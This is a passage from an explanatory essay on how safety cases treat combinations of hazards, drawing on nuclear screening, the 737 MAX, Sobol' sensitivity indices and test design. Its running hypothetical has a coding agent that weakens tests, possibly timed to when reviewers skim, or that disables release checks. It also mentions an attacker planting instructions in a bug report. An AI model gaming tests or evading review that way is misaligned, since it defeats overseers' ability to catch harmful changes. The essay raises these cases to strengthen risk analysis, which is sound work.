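In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how well developers explain choices like these. They work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes risk management for AI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

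The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies tracked between two and four risk domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for justifying why they left risks out. No company scored above 10% for its plans to find new risk domains.

The last two results matter more for omissions than the overall ranking does. A short list is easier to defend if the developer explains what it excluded and keeps looking for what it missed. On paper, few of the companies explained their exclusions, and hardly any kept looking for missed risks. Higher overall scores were possible, since a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, three times the median.

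Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their method also has limits. They assessed published documents, which may omit careful work that a company does or describe work that it never did. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring required subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the work their benchmark came from. A developer that disagrees with that approach to risk management could reasonably dispute the scores.

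Several frameworks have changed since then. The second version of Meta's framework provides for adding risks that the company discovers through literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. But a new risk must still meet all four of Meta's criteria, so the company could find a serious risk and leave it out because nobody can simulate it yet.

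## The view that separate small effects prove little because accidents come from combinations

Systems-safety researchers object to judging risks one at a time, as nuclear analysts and AI developers both tend to do. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the worst accidents in some technologies come from several small failures that interact in ways nobody expected. Such accidents are likely when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening.

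Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply couldn't get through because someone had left its valves closed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The valve appeared shut on the control panel, because the light there showed only the signal sent to the valve and not its position. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. None of these faults would have done much harm alone.

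Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, argues that an accident can happen even if every part works as specified. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

On this view, an analyst who changes one factor and keeps everything else normal learns only what that factor does in normal conditions, so a small effect there doesn't justify leaving the factor out of a safety case.

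Accident histories make this argument look a little stronger than it is. Engineers have already protected most aircraft and power plants against single failures, so most of the remaining accidents will involve several failures, and no one investigates the many combinations that did no harm. But the histories show how a competent analysis of separate parts can miss an accident.

### A failed sensor and the alerts it set off

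The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS activated in manual flight with the flaps up if a sensor showed the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

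Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. It classed the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four grades, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly straight away.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's later review of that assessment, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that Boeing wanted to test the pilots' response to the movement whatever its cause, so it never simulated a failed sensor. A sensor that wrongly reads high also sets off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree, as well as the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing had not tested whether pilots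 facing all of this at once would know which procedure to follow first.

Three Boeing 737 MAX crews faced repeated nose-down movements caused by MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several of these movements before they noticed that they were automatic. The captain cut the power to the stabilizer motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again, and the crew landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew fought more than 20 movements in six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut the power too, but their aircraft was still badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

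The crews responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB wrote before the accident investigations had finished, and it acknowledged that design, training and experience can all affect how pilots respond. Its findings don't prove that the extra alerts caused the crashes, but they show that Boeing's simulator test could not have revealed whether the alerts mattered.

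Boeing's mistake was to consider one effect of a sensor failure separately from the others. Federal regulators had already advised manufacturers to consider combinations of failures, but in this case one failed sensor was enough. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert and indication that could accompany such a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

The payments company could make the same mistake with its coding agent. Timing engineers as they undo a change they already know is bad doesn't show how long they would take to find that change among fifty error messages. In a better drill, someone would plant the fault on a copy of the service and start timing when the alarms go off.

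### One spurious valve at a time

In nuclear fire safety, the assumption that failures come one at a time was explicit. Power and control cables often contain several wires. If a fire destroys the insulation, a live wire can touch another and unintentionally open a valve or start a pump, which engineers call a spurious actuation. One open valve may be harmless if a second valve in the same pipe stays shut, but if both open, the reactor may lose cooling water.

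The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Post-Fire Safe-Shutdown Circuit Analysis Spurious Actuations* (2005), a draft letter to US plant operators, describes two assumptions operators made about spurious actuations during a fire. Some planned for only one. Others planned for several, but expected enough time between them for staff to correct each one. The NRC had accepted both assumptions for specific situations at particular plants. In 1997 the industry argued that a broader analysis would be complex, costly and "not justified for the very small safety benefit", but gave no assessment of how dangerous several failures together might be.

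In 2001 EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own research and trade bodies, ran 18 tests in which they exposed cables to fire. They found that if a live wire energised another wire in the same cable, it had a more than 80% chance of energising several. Spurious actuations could also follow each other too quickly for staff to correct them. The NRC concluded that it was not credible to assume spurious actuations would happen one at a time.

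This kind of dependence can make a combined failure much more likely. Suppose a fire has a 1 in 10 chance of opening each of two valves. Both will open in 1 fire in 100 if they fail independently, but in 8 in 100 if the second opens in 80% of the fires that open the first. The 80% figure comes from tests on wires, not valves, but an analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities would make the same kind of error with either.

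The NRC's tests, published in 2008, also showed that failures could come in rapid succession. A later series on direct-current circuits, published in 2012, revealed a combination new to the researchers. These circuits have no connection to earth, so a single short to earth normally does nothing. But according to the NRC's *Electrical Cable Test Results and Analysis During Fire Exposure (ELECTRA-FIRE)*, several shorts together could operate a device, because current passed from one damaged cable to another through the earth connection. This could happen even to a cable alone in a metal conduit, where it might seem protected from other cables.

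### How analysts screen combinations

Risk analysts can accept all this and still defend screening. They treat a pair of hazards as one new hazard and ask whether it is frequent or severe enough to need detailed study. They first sort the pairs by how the two hazards are related, because the relationship determines how to estimate the chance that both occur.

| Relation between the hazards | Example | What the analyst needs to estimate |
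|---|---|---|
| One causes the other | An earthquake causes a tsunami | How often the first occurs, and how likely it is to cause the second |
| They share a cause | A storm brings high wind and heavy rain | How often the shared cause produces both |
| They coincide by chance | An earthquake strikes during a heatwave | How often each occurs, and how long the effects of the first last |

Taekema and Brinkman (2019), in *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, applied a method of this kind to the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. They first decided which hazards to bring back after single-hazard screening. Hazards dropped because they are extremely rare can stay out, since a combination can't occur more often than its rarest member, but those dropped because the plant can withstand them must come back. A building may, for example, survive either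 a falling container or an extreme wind alone, but not both together. At Petten this rule brought back extreme rain and extreme snow, making eight hazards in all.

They examined the pairs in both orders, because strong wind can cause a flood inside the plant but a flood inside the plant can't cause wind. They also paired each hazard with itself, which gave 64 combinations. An analyst could drop a combination for any of three reasons:

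1. The analysis of another event already covers it.
2. It affects the main safety systems no more than one of its hazards would alone.
3. Its frequency is below the cut-off, which at Petten was one in a billion per year.

For two hazards that coincide by chance, the frequency is:

frequency of A followed by B = frequency of A × frequency of B × (hours to recover from A / 8,760)

The last term is the share of a year during which the plant is still recovering from A. If each hazard occurs once in 1,000 years and recovery takes a week, the result is about one in 50 million per year. That is about 20 times the Petten cut-off, so this pair would need a closer look.

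Taekema and Brinkman assumed that every hazard took a week to recover from and that every coincidence of hazards damaged the reactor core. Under these deliberately pessimistic assumptions, nine coincidental pairs remained above the cut-off. Three involved dropping a heavy load, which in the model either damaged the core by itself or did nothing, so the second hazard made no difference. The other six were less severe than a large leak of cooling water. They fell below the cut-off when the calculation used the chance of core damage after such a leak instead of assuming that damage was certain, which left no combinations.

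That result depends on judgement as well as arithmetic. To decide whether two hazards are linked, the analyst may only have to ask whether one could conceivably cause or accompany the other. If a link exists but nobody imagines it, the pair is classed as coincidental and assigned a frequency that is much too low. The cable tests illustrate this risk, since operators had assumed a delay between failures and a fire did not produce that delay.

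### What survived at Paks

Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues (2022) found combinations of external hazards that mattered at the Paks plant in Hungary. In *Assessing the Impact of Combined External Events*, they mapped all 666 possible pairs of 37 hazards. They then selected seven combinations for detailed assessment, some with more than two hazards. They had to calculate the risk for two of the seven combinations.

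One of the two was a chance coincidence of an earthquake and hot weather. A moderate earthquake could stop the plant's ventilation and cooling, and moderately hot weather could then overheat safety equipment. The plant could cope with a stronger earthquake alone or hotter weather alone. The analysts put the risk of core damage at about 1.7 in 10 million per year. They called this an upper bound because it relied on rough expert estimates of how equipment would perform in the heat. Shifting those estimates by one degree Celsius doubled or halved the result.

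The other combination was wind and snow, where wind could cut the plant off from the power grid while snow blocked the air intakes of its backup diesel generators. This added a risk of about 2 in 100 million per year. Together the two combinations came to about 1% of the risk from single external hazards other than earthquakes.

The study therefore gives some support to both sides. Screening reduced hundreds of pairs to a manageable few, and their total risk was small. But an analyst who looked only at extreme earthquakes and extreme heat would have missed the more moderate combination. The detailed work also showed that the diesel generators discharged their cooling water into the same drains that carried away rain, so a storm that cut the power could fill the drains just as the generators started to use them. The plant had recently added two pipelines, which removed the problem.

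Siklossy and colleagues gave their conclusions by category of hazard instead of writing up each of the 666 pairs. This is easier to read but harder for a reviewer to check. An assurance theorist would probably want at least a short reason for each pair.

*Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, July 2026) is a Japanese proposal for making such screening more uniform. It suggests a quick first screening, followed by three stages that examine the hazards, the damage to equipment and the response of the whole plant. In the second stage, an analyst working quantitatively assumes that any combination of hazards that occurs will damage the core, and allows for strong equipment or a good response by staff only later.

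The first screening uses much the same criteria as single-hazard screening elsewhere. One criterion screens out hazards, such as snow, that staff have time to deal with. That reason for leaving out a hazard is weaker for combinations, because another emergency may keep the same staff busy. At Paks, snow clearing was one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

Choi and colleagues keep some hazards only because of what they might do in combination with others. A chemical spill on a nearby road might pose little danger to a reactor by itself, but it could stop workers from reaching equipment that another hazard has damaged. Kumar, Raimond and colleagues (2016), in *How to Introduce Hazards in Level 1 PSA*, also warned against dropping hazards that threaten a plant only in combination.

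The Japanese example puts 25 hazards into 16 groups, which cuts the number of pairs from 300 to 120. The last three stages are still only a concept, so it is not yet known how many combinations they would remove.

### 435 pairs and 4,060 triples

Most of this work concerns pairs, but Three Mile Island involved at least four separate faults. Thirty factors make 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 groups of four. At an hour each, the pairs would take one analyst about eleven working weeks and the triples about two years. Instead of trying to list every triple, the Paks team looked through its chart of pairs for larger combinations and tried to identify causes that could trigger several hazards at once.

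An analyst can skip some combinations of hazards because three hazards can't occur together more often than any two of them do. If a pair is below the cut-off even when the analyst assumes the worst consequences, so is every larger group that contains it. The analyst can't do this for pairs dropped because their effects were mild, since a third hazard might remove the safeguard that kept them mild.

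The cut-off also needs to be stricter for pairs than for single hazards because there are more pairs to add up. At the US single-hazard cut-off, 435 omitted pairs could together exceed four times the total risk on which that cut-off is based. At the Petten cut-off, they would add less than one in two million.

Rarity is much less useful for screening the conditions around an AI agent, because many of those conditions occur every day. Suppose the payments company's agent edits a test in a tenth of its changes, and reviewers skim a tenth of all changes. Even if the two are unrelated, they will coincide in 1 change in 100, or twice a day if the agent makes 200 changes a day. That is too often to dismiss as rare, so to leave the pair out of its argument, the company would have to test the two together and show that they do no more damage than one of them alone.

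### Constraints on hazardous states

Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. He thought society should abandon nuclear power. Leveson, who is more optimistic, recommends that engineers identify the states in which a system could cause harm and design constraints that keep it out of those states, whatever the cause.

Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses that people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst maps which people and machines control each part of the system. For each command they can give, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it for too long. The analyst then turns the answers into constraints on the design.

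At the payments company, one hazardous state is a live service running a change that engineers can't quickly undo. A suitable constraint would prevent any change from going live unless a working earlier version is ready to replace it. The release software could enforce this by practising the switch back on a copy of the service before each release. This would protect the service equally well whether the agent had weakened a test, a reviewer had skimmed the change, or something unforeseen had gone wrong.

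This is an advantage over a list of combinations, but an analyst can still leave out a hazardous state or a way around a constraint. For example, restoring the earlier code won't repair customer records that the faulty version has already corrupted, so the company would need another constraint for its data. If the agent can edit the release software, it may also be able to switch off the check.

US fire rules already contain a constraint of this kind, because they require one set of the equipment that shuts down the reactor to stay free of fire damage. *Resolution of Issues Related to Fire-Induced Circuit Failures* (Borchardt, 2008) set out the NRC staff's plan for applying this requirement to spurious actuations. An operator can separate the protected set from its duplicate with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. If there are fire detectors and automatic suppression, the options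 also include a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of space with nothing in it that could burn. If the separation works, it doesn't matter which wires touch on the burning side. Operators still have to consider combinations of failures in other equipment that could prevent a safe shutdown, but they may rely on staff to correct those failures by hand.

The systems view gives no rule for when to stop looking. Three commands that can each go wrong in four ways produce only twelve questions, but the analyst must then ask why each unsafe command might occur, and every cause has further causes. Leveson doesn't use probabilities to rule out any of these causes, partly because she thinks nobody can credibly estimate probabilities for software and human decisions. A safety case has to stop somewhere, and her approach explains why a small separate effect is a bad reason to stop but offers little help in finding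 a good one.

The NRC faced this problem after the cable tests. In a 2005 draft letter, its staff said that operators should consider all possible spurious actuations and their cumulative effect. The commissioners refused to issue the letter. Vietti-Cook (2006) recorded in *Staff Requirements* that the draft did not make clear to operators what analysis would be sufficient. The commissioners also saw no need for immediate action, since plants had several other layers of fire protection.

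The agency's inspectors already limited the combinations they considered. Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Approach for Post-Fire Safe-Shutdown Circuit Inspections* (2004), they assumed damage to at most two cables in each scenario and examined only three or four of the combinations most likely to interfere with a shutdown, even though a single seven-wire cable contains 21 pairs of wires. The NRC stated that a real fire could damage more than two cables, but it left failures that required damage to three or more for further research.

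## How a factor with little effect alone can carry most of the risk

A condition that has no effect by itself can account for almost all the harm a system causes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the payments company's weakened tests (condition A) and skimming reviewers (condition B) are each present in 1% of changes. If we assume for now that they are independent, both are present in 1 change in 10,000. The probability that a change causes a long outage is 0.5 if both conditions are present and one in a million if only one or neither is.

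An engineer who starts from a clean baseline, with neither condition present, and then adds A will find that the risk stays at one in a million. Adding B alone has no effect either. On this evidence the company might drop both factors from its safety case. But the risk per change across all the company's work is:

0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 = about 0.000051

The first term, for changes with both conditions, makes up about 98% of the total. If the agent makes 200 changes a day, the company can expect a long outage about every 98 days. If A and B never coincided, it could expect one about every 14 years.

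If the engineer averages over B instead of keeping it absent, the risk with A present is about 0.005, or 5,000 times the risk without A. Both results are correct measures of A's marginal influence, so a safety case that cites a small marginal influence needs to specify whether the other factors were held fixed or averaged over.

### The first-order index and the total effect

Global sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output varies as its inputs vary over their whole range. Its two most common measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. To apply them here, let Y be the probability of a long outage given the conditions, which is 0.5 if A and B are both present and one in a million otherwise.

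The first-order index, S, is the share of the variation in Y that A explains by itself:

S = V[E(Y | A)] / V(Y)

E is an average, V is a variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and the vertical bar means "given". The analyst calculates the average of Y for each value of A, then takes the variance of those averages. The average is 0.005 with A present and nearly zero with A absent. Because A is present in only 1% of changes, the variance of these averages is 0.25 millionths. The variance of Y is 25 millionths, so S is about 0.01.

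The total-effect index, T, also includes every interaction that involves A:

T = E[V(Y | every factor except A)] / V(Y)

To calculate T, the analyst fixes all the other factors, measures how much Y still varies with A, and averages the result over the settings of those other factors. When B is absent, A makes no difference, so the variance is zero. When B is present, Y is 0.5 in 1% of changes and nearly zero in the rest, so the variance is about 2,475 millionths. B is present 1% of the time, so the average is about 24.75 millionths, and T is about 0.99.

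The figures for B are the same. The two first-order indices add up to only 0.02, and the interaction between A and B accounts for the other 0.98 of the variance. This is a share of variation and not of harm, and its closeness to the 98% above is a coincidence. (Fussell-Vesely importance, the nuclear measure, is a share of harm, and would be about 98% for each condition.)

### Ranking a factor and fixing it

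According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008), the two indices suit different decisions. An analyst who wants to know which factor to investigate first should rank the factors by S, the average reduction in variance from learning one factor's true value. A low S for A is therefore reasonable, because the company would usually learn that A was absent, and even if A was present, B probably wouldn't be.

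Leaving a factor out of a model is a different decision, known as factor fixing. The analyst sets the factor to a constant and assumes that the choice of constant hardly affects the output. S = 0 is necessary to justify this but not sufficient, whereas T = 0 is both necessary and sufficient. T is an average of variances, which can't be negative, so if T is zero, every variance that counts towards it must be zero too. The factor then has no effect at any setting of the others that the model allows.

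A standard test function, published by Ishigami and Homma in 1990, has an input whose first-order index is exactly zero although the input matters:

Y = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁

Each input is equally likely to take any value between −π and π. The third input, X₃, appears only in the last term, where it multiplies sin X₁. As OpenTURNS's *The Ishigami function* explains, X₃ therefore has no first-order effect but does have a total effect, through its interaction with X₁. Moving X₃ from 0 to π can raise or lower Y by up to 9.7, depending on X₁. These effects cancel on average, so S is 0, but T is about 0.24.

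Averaging over the other factors would have shown that A matters in the company's example, but it doesn't show that X₃ matters here. An agent's tool might behave like X₃ if it prevented outages in some settings and caused them in others. A company that compared only the average number of outages with and without the tool could conclude that the tool didn't matter.

### How much error comes from fixing the small factors

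T is rarely exactly zero, so analysts choose a cut-off, often 0.01 and sometimes as high as 0.2. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis* that modellers often fix factors without knowing how large an error this causes, and gave a theorem for estimating the average error. If the analyst picks the fixed value at random from the factor's own distribution, the average squared error is 2T times the variance of Y.

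Analysts don't usually pick the constant at random, and the choice can change the estimate greatly. If the payments company assumes that A is always absent, it will estimate a risk of one in a million, about 51 times too low. If it assumes that A is always present, it will estimate 0.005, about 98 times too high. The second figure is a bounding estimate, so a company that could tolerate a risk of 0.005 per change could stop tracking A, even though A's T is 0.99.

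Wang, Guillaume and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach*, measured the errors directly. They took a mathematical function with 21 inputs, ranging from very influential to almost irrelevant, fixed the least influential inputs in groups, and compared the function's output with and without the fixing. They first limited the average error to 5% and later relaxed the limit to 6%.

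Fixing every input with T below 0.01 would have meant fixing ten inputs, with an error of 7.7%, above either limit. Wang and colleagues checked the error itself and found that they could fix nine. The error also depended on the values at which the inputs were fixed. Fixing the six least influential inputs at the most favourable value gave an error of at most 1.83%, but at the worst values the error reached 7.4%. At those values, each of the six shifts the output by only 1 to 1.4%, but all in the same direction. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when they screen out many small hazards one at a time.

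The choice of error measure also mattered. A reduced model with twelve inputs would have passed a test based on its correlation with the full model, even though its average error would have been nearly 20%. A reduced model's output can rise and fall with the full model's and still be consistently too large or too small.

The function is artificial, so these percentages don't carry over to a coding agent. Wang and colleagues relaxed their limit partly to avoid further computation. That is reasonable when demonstrating a method, but in a safety case, raising the acceptable error after seeing the results would need separate justification. The study still gives a good reason to distrust a fixed cut-off for T. A developer can copy its main step by comparing results with the factor varying and with the factor fixed at the value the safety case will assume.

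### Finding the combination by testing

If the payments company tests the agent on randomly chosen changes, it needs about 59,000 trials, or about ten months of the agent's work, for a 95% chance of seeing a long outage. If engineers instead set up changes in which A and B are both present, ten trials give a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one. These trials don't measure how often A and B occur together in real use, so the company has to estimate that frequency from its logs and multiply it by the outage rate in the trials.

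Showing that the pair is harmless would take longer. Suppose the company wants to show that A and B together add less than one in a million to the risk per change. Since they occur together in 1 change in 10,000, the outage probability with both present must be below 1 in 100. As with the drills for undoing changes, showing this takes about 300 trials without a failure, here with both factors present. If the company tested random changes instead, it would need about 3 million trials without an outage to show that the total risk was below one in a million, though those trials would also cover other combinations.

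The company has to know which two conditions to combine. If it has a list of 20 conditions, each present or absent, it can choose among several designs. In the table, a setting is one combination of conditions, and each setting may need several trials because the outcome is partly random.

| Design | Settings for *k* conditions | Settings for 20 | Does it test A with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | *k* + 1 | 21 | Never |
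| Elementary effects, ten rounds | 10 × (*k* + 1) | 210 | Almost certainly |
| Each condition alone and each pair | 1 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | 211 | Yes, once |
| Random sampling for S and T, 1,000 samples | 1,000 × (*k* + 2) | 22,000 | In about one study in three |
| Fully crossed | 2 to the power *k* | 1,048,576 | Yes, in a quarter of settings |

In a one-at-a-time design, engineers test a baseline and then change each factor separately. The online introduction *Sensitivity Analysis* recommends this design only as a low-effort preliminary check, because it assumes that the factors don't interact.

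The elementary-effects method, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, repeats the one-at-a-time test from different starting points. The engineers choose a random combination of conditions, switch each condition in turn, and record how much the risk changes at each step. After repeating this from other random combinations, they average the changes for each condition, ignoring plus and minus signs so that opposite effects can't cancel. Saltelli and colleagues consider this average a good substitute for T when the aim is to fix factors. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the method identified the same nine inputs as the Sobol' indices with 1,760 runs instead of 18,400.

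The method works well on A and B because it makes each condition present in half the settings, however rare the condition is in real use. Switching A has a large effect whenever B is present, so the chance of missing that effect in all ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. But if an outage required A and four other conditions together, switching A would matter in only one round in 16, and ten rounds would miss the effect about half the time.

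A fully crossed design tests every combination of conditions. With only A and B, there are four settings, so ten trials of each take 40 trials, but each extra condition doubles the number of settings. A fractional design saves work by testing a chosen subset, but it assumes that complicated interactions are negligible, which is often the point in dispute. With three conditions, for example, a half-size design has four settings instead of eight, and the analyst can't distinguish the effect of the third condition alone from the joint effect of the first two.

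Even a study designed to estimate T can miss the interaction if it samples conditions at their real frequencies. With 1,000 samples, about two out of three studies using the standard method would never include A and B together. Every sampled setting would then give the same risk of one in a million, so the analyst would see no variation to explain.

### Assumptions about how often and how independently

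T depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the agent now weakens a test in 99.9% of changes, while reviewers still skim 1%. The risk is 0.005 per change and almost all of it requires A, but A's T is only about 0.001, because a condition that is almost always present explains very little variation. The low value supports treating A as always present, but not leaving A out of the safety case, because a reader would take the omission to mean that the tests were sound.

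The frequencies can also change after the analysis. If the company asks the agent to write more tests and A rises from 1% to 10% of changes, the risk rises almost tenfold. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) proposes an index for this kind of change. The analyst shifts the assumed distribution of one input and recalculates the probability of failure by reweighting runs already made. In a test on a version of the Ishigami function, where failure means an output below a threshold, shifting the average of the third input from the middle of its range almost to either end made failure about 11 times as likely.

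The usual interpretation of T also requires the inputs to be independent. A and B might well not be, since a weakened test is more likely to pass, and reviewers are more likely to skim a change that passes its tests. If reviewers skim 20% of the changes in which the agent has weakened a test, but still 1% of all changes, the risk is nearly 20 times what it would be if A and B were independent.

In the extreme case, A and B always occur together. Neither can then vary once the other is fixed, so the formula gives T = 0 for both. An analyst who applied the rule for factor fixing without checking independence would drop the two conditions that together cause nearly all the outages.

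Plischke and Borgonovo, in *What about totals?*, found no consensus on how to handle linked factors. They suggest asking whether knowing a factor's value changes the whole distribution of the output, which still makes sense when factors are linked. Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to model the link explicitly where they can. The payments company could do this by making the chance of skimming depend on whether the tests passed.

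### Measures aimed at the failure itself

A measure based on variance can overlook a rare disaster if the output also varies for ordinary reasons. Suppose the company measures release delays in minutes, heavy traffic adds ten minutes to half of all releases, and A and B together add an average of 30 minutes. A's T is then only about 0.004, because the everyday delays contribute far more variance than the rare outages. Under the common 0.01 cut-off, the company would fix A at a constant value.

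Fixing a factor can also remove extreme results while leaving the average almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the function (0.5x₁ + x₂)², whose inputs range from 0 to 1. Fixing x₁ at 0.5 barely changes the mean but lowers the largest possible output from 2.25 to about 1.56. They recommend other error measures, such as the probability of failure, for analysts who care about extremes.

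Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish target sensitivity analysis, which identifies the factors that affect whether a failure happens, from conditional sensitivity analysis, which identifies the factors that affect the outcome among failures. For target sensitivity analysis, the analyst can replace the output with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then calculate S and T as before.

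Lemaître and colleagues did this for their version of the Ishigami function, which failed in 614 of 100,000 random runs. The change reversed the order of the inputs:

| Input | S, whole output | T, whole output | S, failure | T, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| X₂ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The third input has the lowest T for the output as a whole but the highest for failure. All three first-order indices for failure are small, because a failure requires particular values of all three inputs at once. Lemaître and colleagues thought the high T values did not distinguish the inputs well enough. That is a drawback for ranking the inputs, but the high values are useful for deciding what a safety case may omit, because they indicate that none of the three can be left out.

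A factor that doesn't affect whether a failure happens may still determine how bad it is. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) shows this with a two-input model. The first input alone determines whether the system fails, and the second affects the output only after a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second input scores 0 for its influence on whether failure occurs. Among failures, it scores 0.77 for its influence on the output, compared with 0.08 for the first input.

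At the payments company, the quality of the backups might be such a factor. It doesn't affect whether a bad change stops the service, but it greatly affects how long the service stays down. So if a safety case is meant to show that no outage will last longer than an hour, an analysis based on the number of outages of any length can't justify leaving out the backups.

### Estimating T from few failures

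The values of T used so far are exact, but a company can calculate T exactly only if it already knows the risk in every setting. In practice it has to estimate T from a limited number of runs, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the formula it uses. *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight formulas on randomly generated test functions with between 3 and 100 inputs, and found that a few were much more accurate than the rest. A company should therefore give an error range with any low estimate and compare the upper end of that range with the cut-off.

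Failures are especially hard to study because random runs produce so few of them. Derennes and colleagues get around this by searching for failures in stages. They keep the runs whose output is closest to the failure threshold, make small changes to them, and repeat until they have a large sample of failures. They can then estimate each factor's influence from that sample.

This works if the output gives some sign that a failure is getting closer. The example of A and B has no such sign, since the risk stays at one in a million until both conditions are present. The company would need a more gradual measure, such as how many of a reviewer's checks a bad change got past.

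*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) extends the Sobol' indices to dependent inputs and calculates them from failures alone. Its estimates of first-order indices are good for any number of inputs, but its estimates of total effects are good only when there are few. This limits its use for safety cases, because deciding which factors to leave out requires the total effects, and the list of factors is usually long.

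### An adversary chooses the inputs

All these averages assume that the conditions arise at some natural rate, but someone who wants to cause an outage will try to create them. If an attacker can bring about both A and B, the risk of an outage is 0.5 per attempt, even though the two conditions coincide in only 1 in 10,000 ordinary changes. An attacker who controls only A, perhaps by planting instructions in a bug report, has about a 0.005 chance of causing an outage per attempt and an even chance of causing at least one in about 140 attempts.

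The agent could have a similar effect if it pursued aims of its own and could tell when reviewers were busy. If it weakened tests in 1% of changes, but only when the reviewer was going to skim, weakened tests and skimmed reviews would coincide 100 times as often as they would by chance. Each might still appear in 1% of changes in the company's logs, as before.

For deliberate harm, a safety case needs evidence about the worst combination that an attacker or the agent could bring about. A crossed test provides some of this evidence because it measures the harm in each setting without assuming how often that setting occurs. Red teams can also search for conditions that make A dangerous, including conditions that aren't on the company's list.

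## How often combinations matter in engineered systems and in AI

In the invented example of the payments company, weakened tests and skimming reviewers cause harm only in combination. If such pairs are rare enough in real systems, a developer can justifiably test factors one at a time and study combinations only when given a particular reason to. Engineers have data on how common they are from industrial experiments and ordinary software, but the evidence for AI models is newer and much more limited.

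### Which factors interact in published experiments

In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of the factors' settings, usually two per factor. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey reanalysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006). They called an effect active if it stood out statistically from the other effects in the same data. About 41% of factors had an active effect on their own, and about 11% of pairs of factors had an active interaction.

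Two factors were much more likely to interact if each had an active effect on its own. About a third of such pairs interacted, compared with about 1 in 20 pairs where only one factor had an active effect and 1 in 200 where neither did. The 1 in 200 rate supports dropping factors that have no active effect of their own. But thirty such factors make 435 pairs, so at that rate an analyst who dropped them all would leave out about two active interactions.

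The 1 in 200 figure also holds only for analysts who average over the other factors, as those experimenters did. If the payments company ran a factorial experiment on its agent, half the changes with a weakened test would also have a reviewer who skims. Weakened tests would then raise the average outage rate from almost zero to 25%, and so would skimming. Both factors would count as active and belong to the group in which a third of pairs interact. An engineer who changes one factor at a time from a clean baseline would see no effect from either, and so can't rely on the 1 in 200 figure.

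Experiments like these also tend to measure an ordinary response, such as a part's strength, over a range of settings where the process works. The data would not show a sudden failure outside that range.

### How many conditions a software failure needs

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from the testing of a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies of other software.

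About two thirds of the NASA failures needed only one condition, and about 93% needed at most two. The figures for recalled medical devices were similar. But in an early version of the Mozilla browser, only about 30% of failures needed just one condition. No failure found in the browser or in the Apache web server needed more than six conditions.

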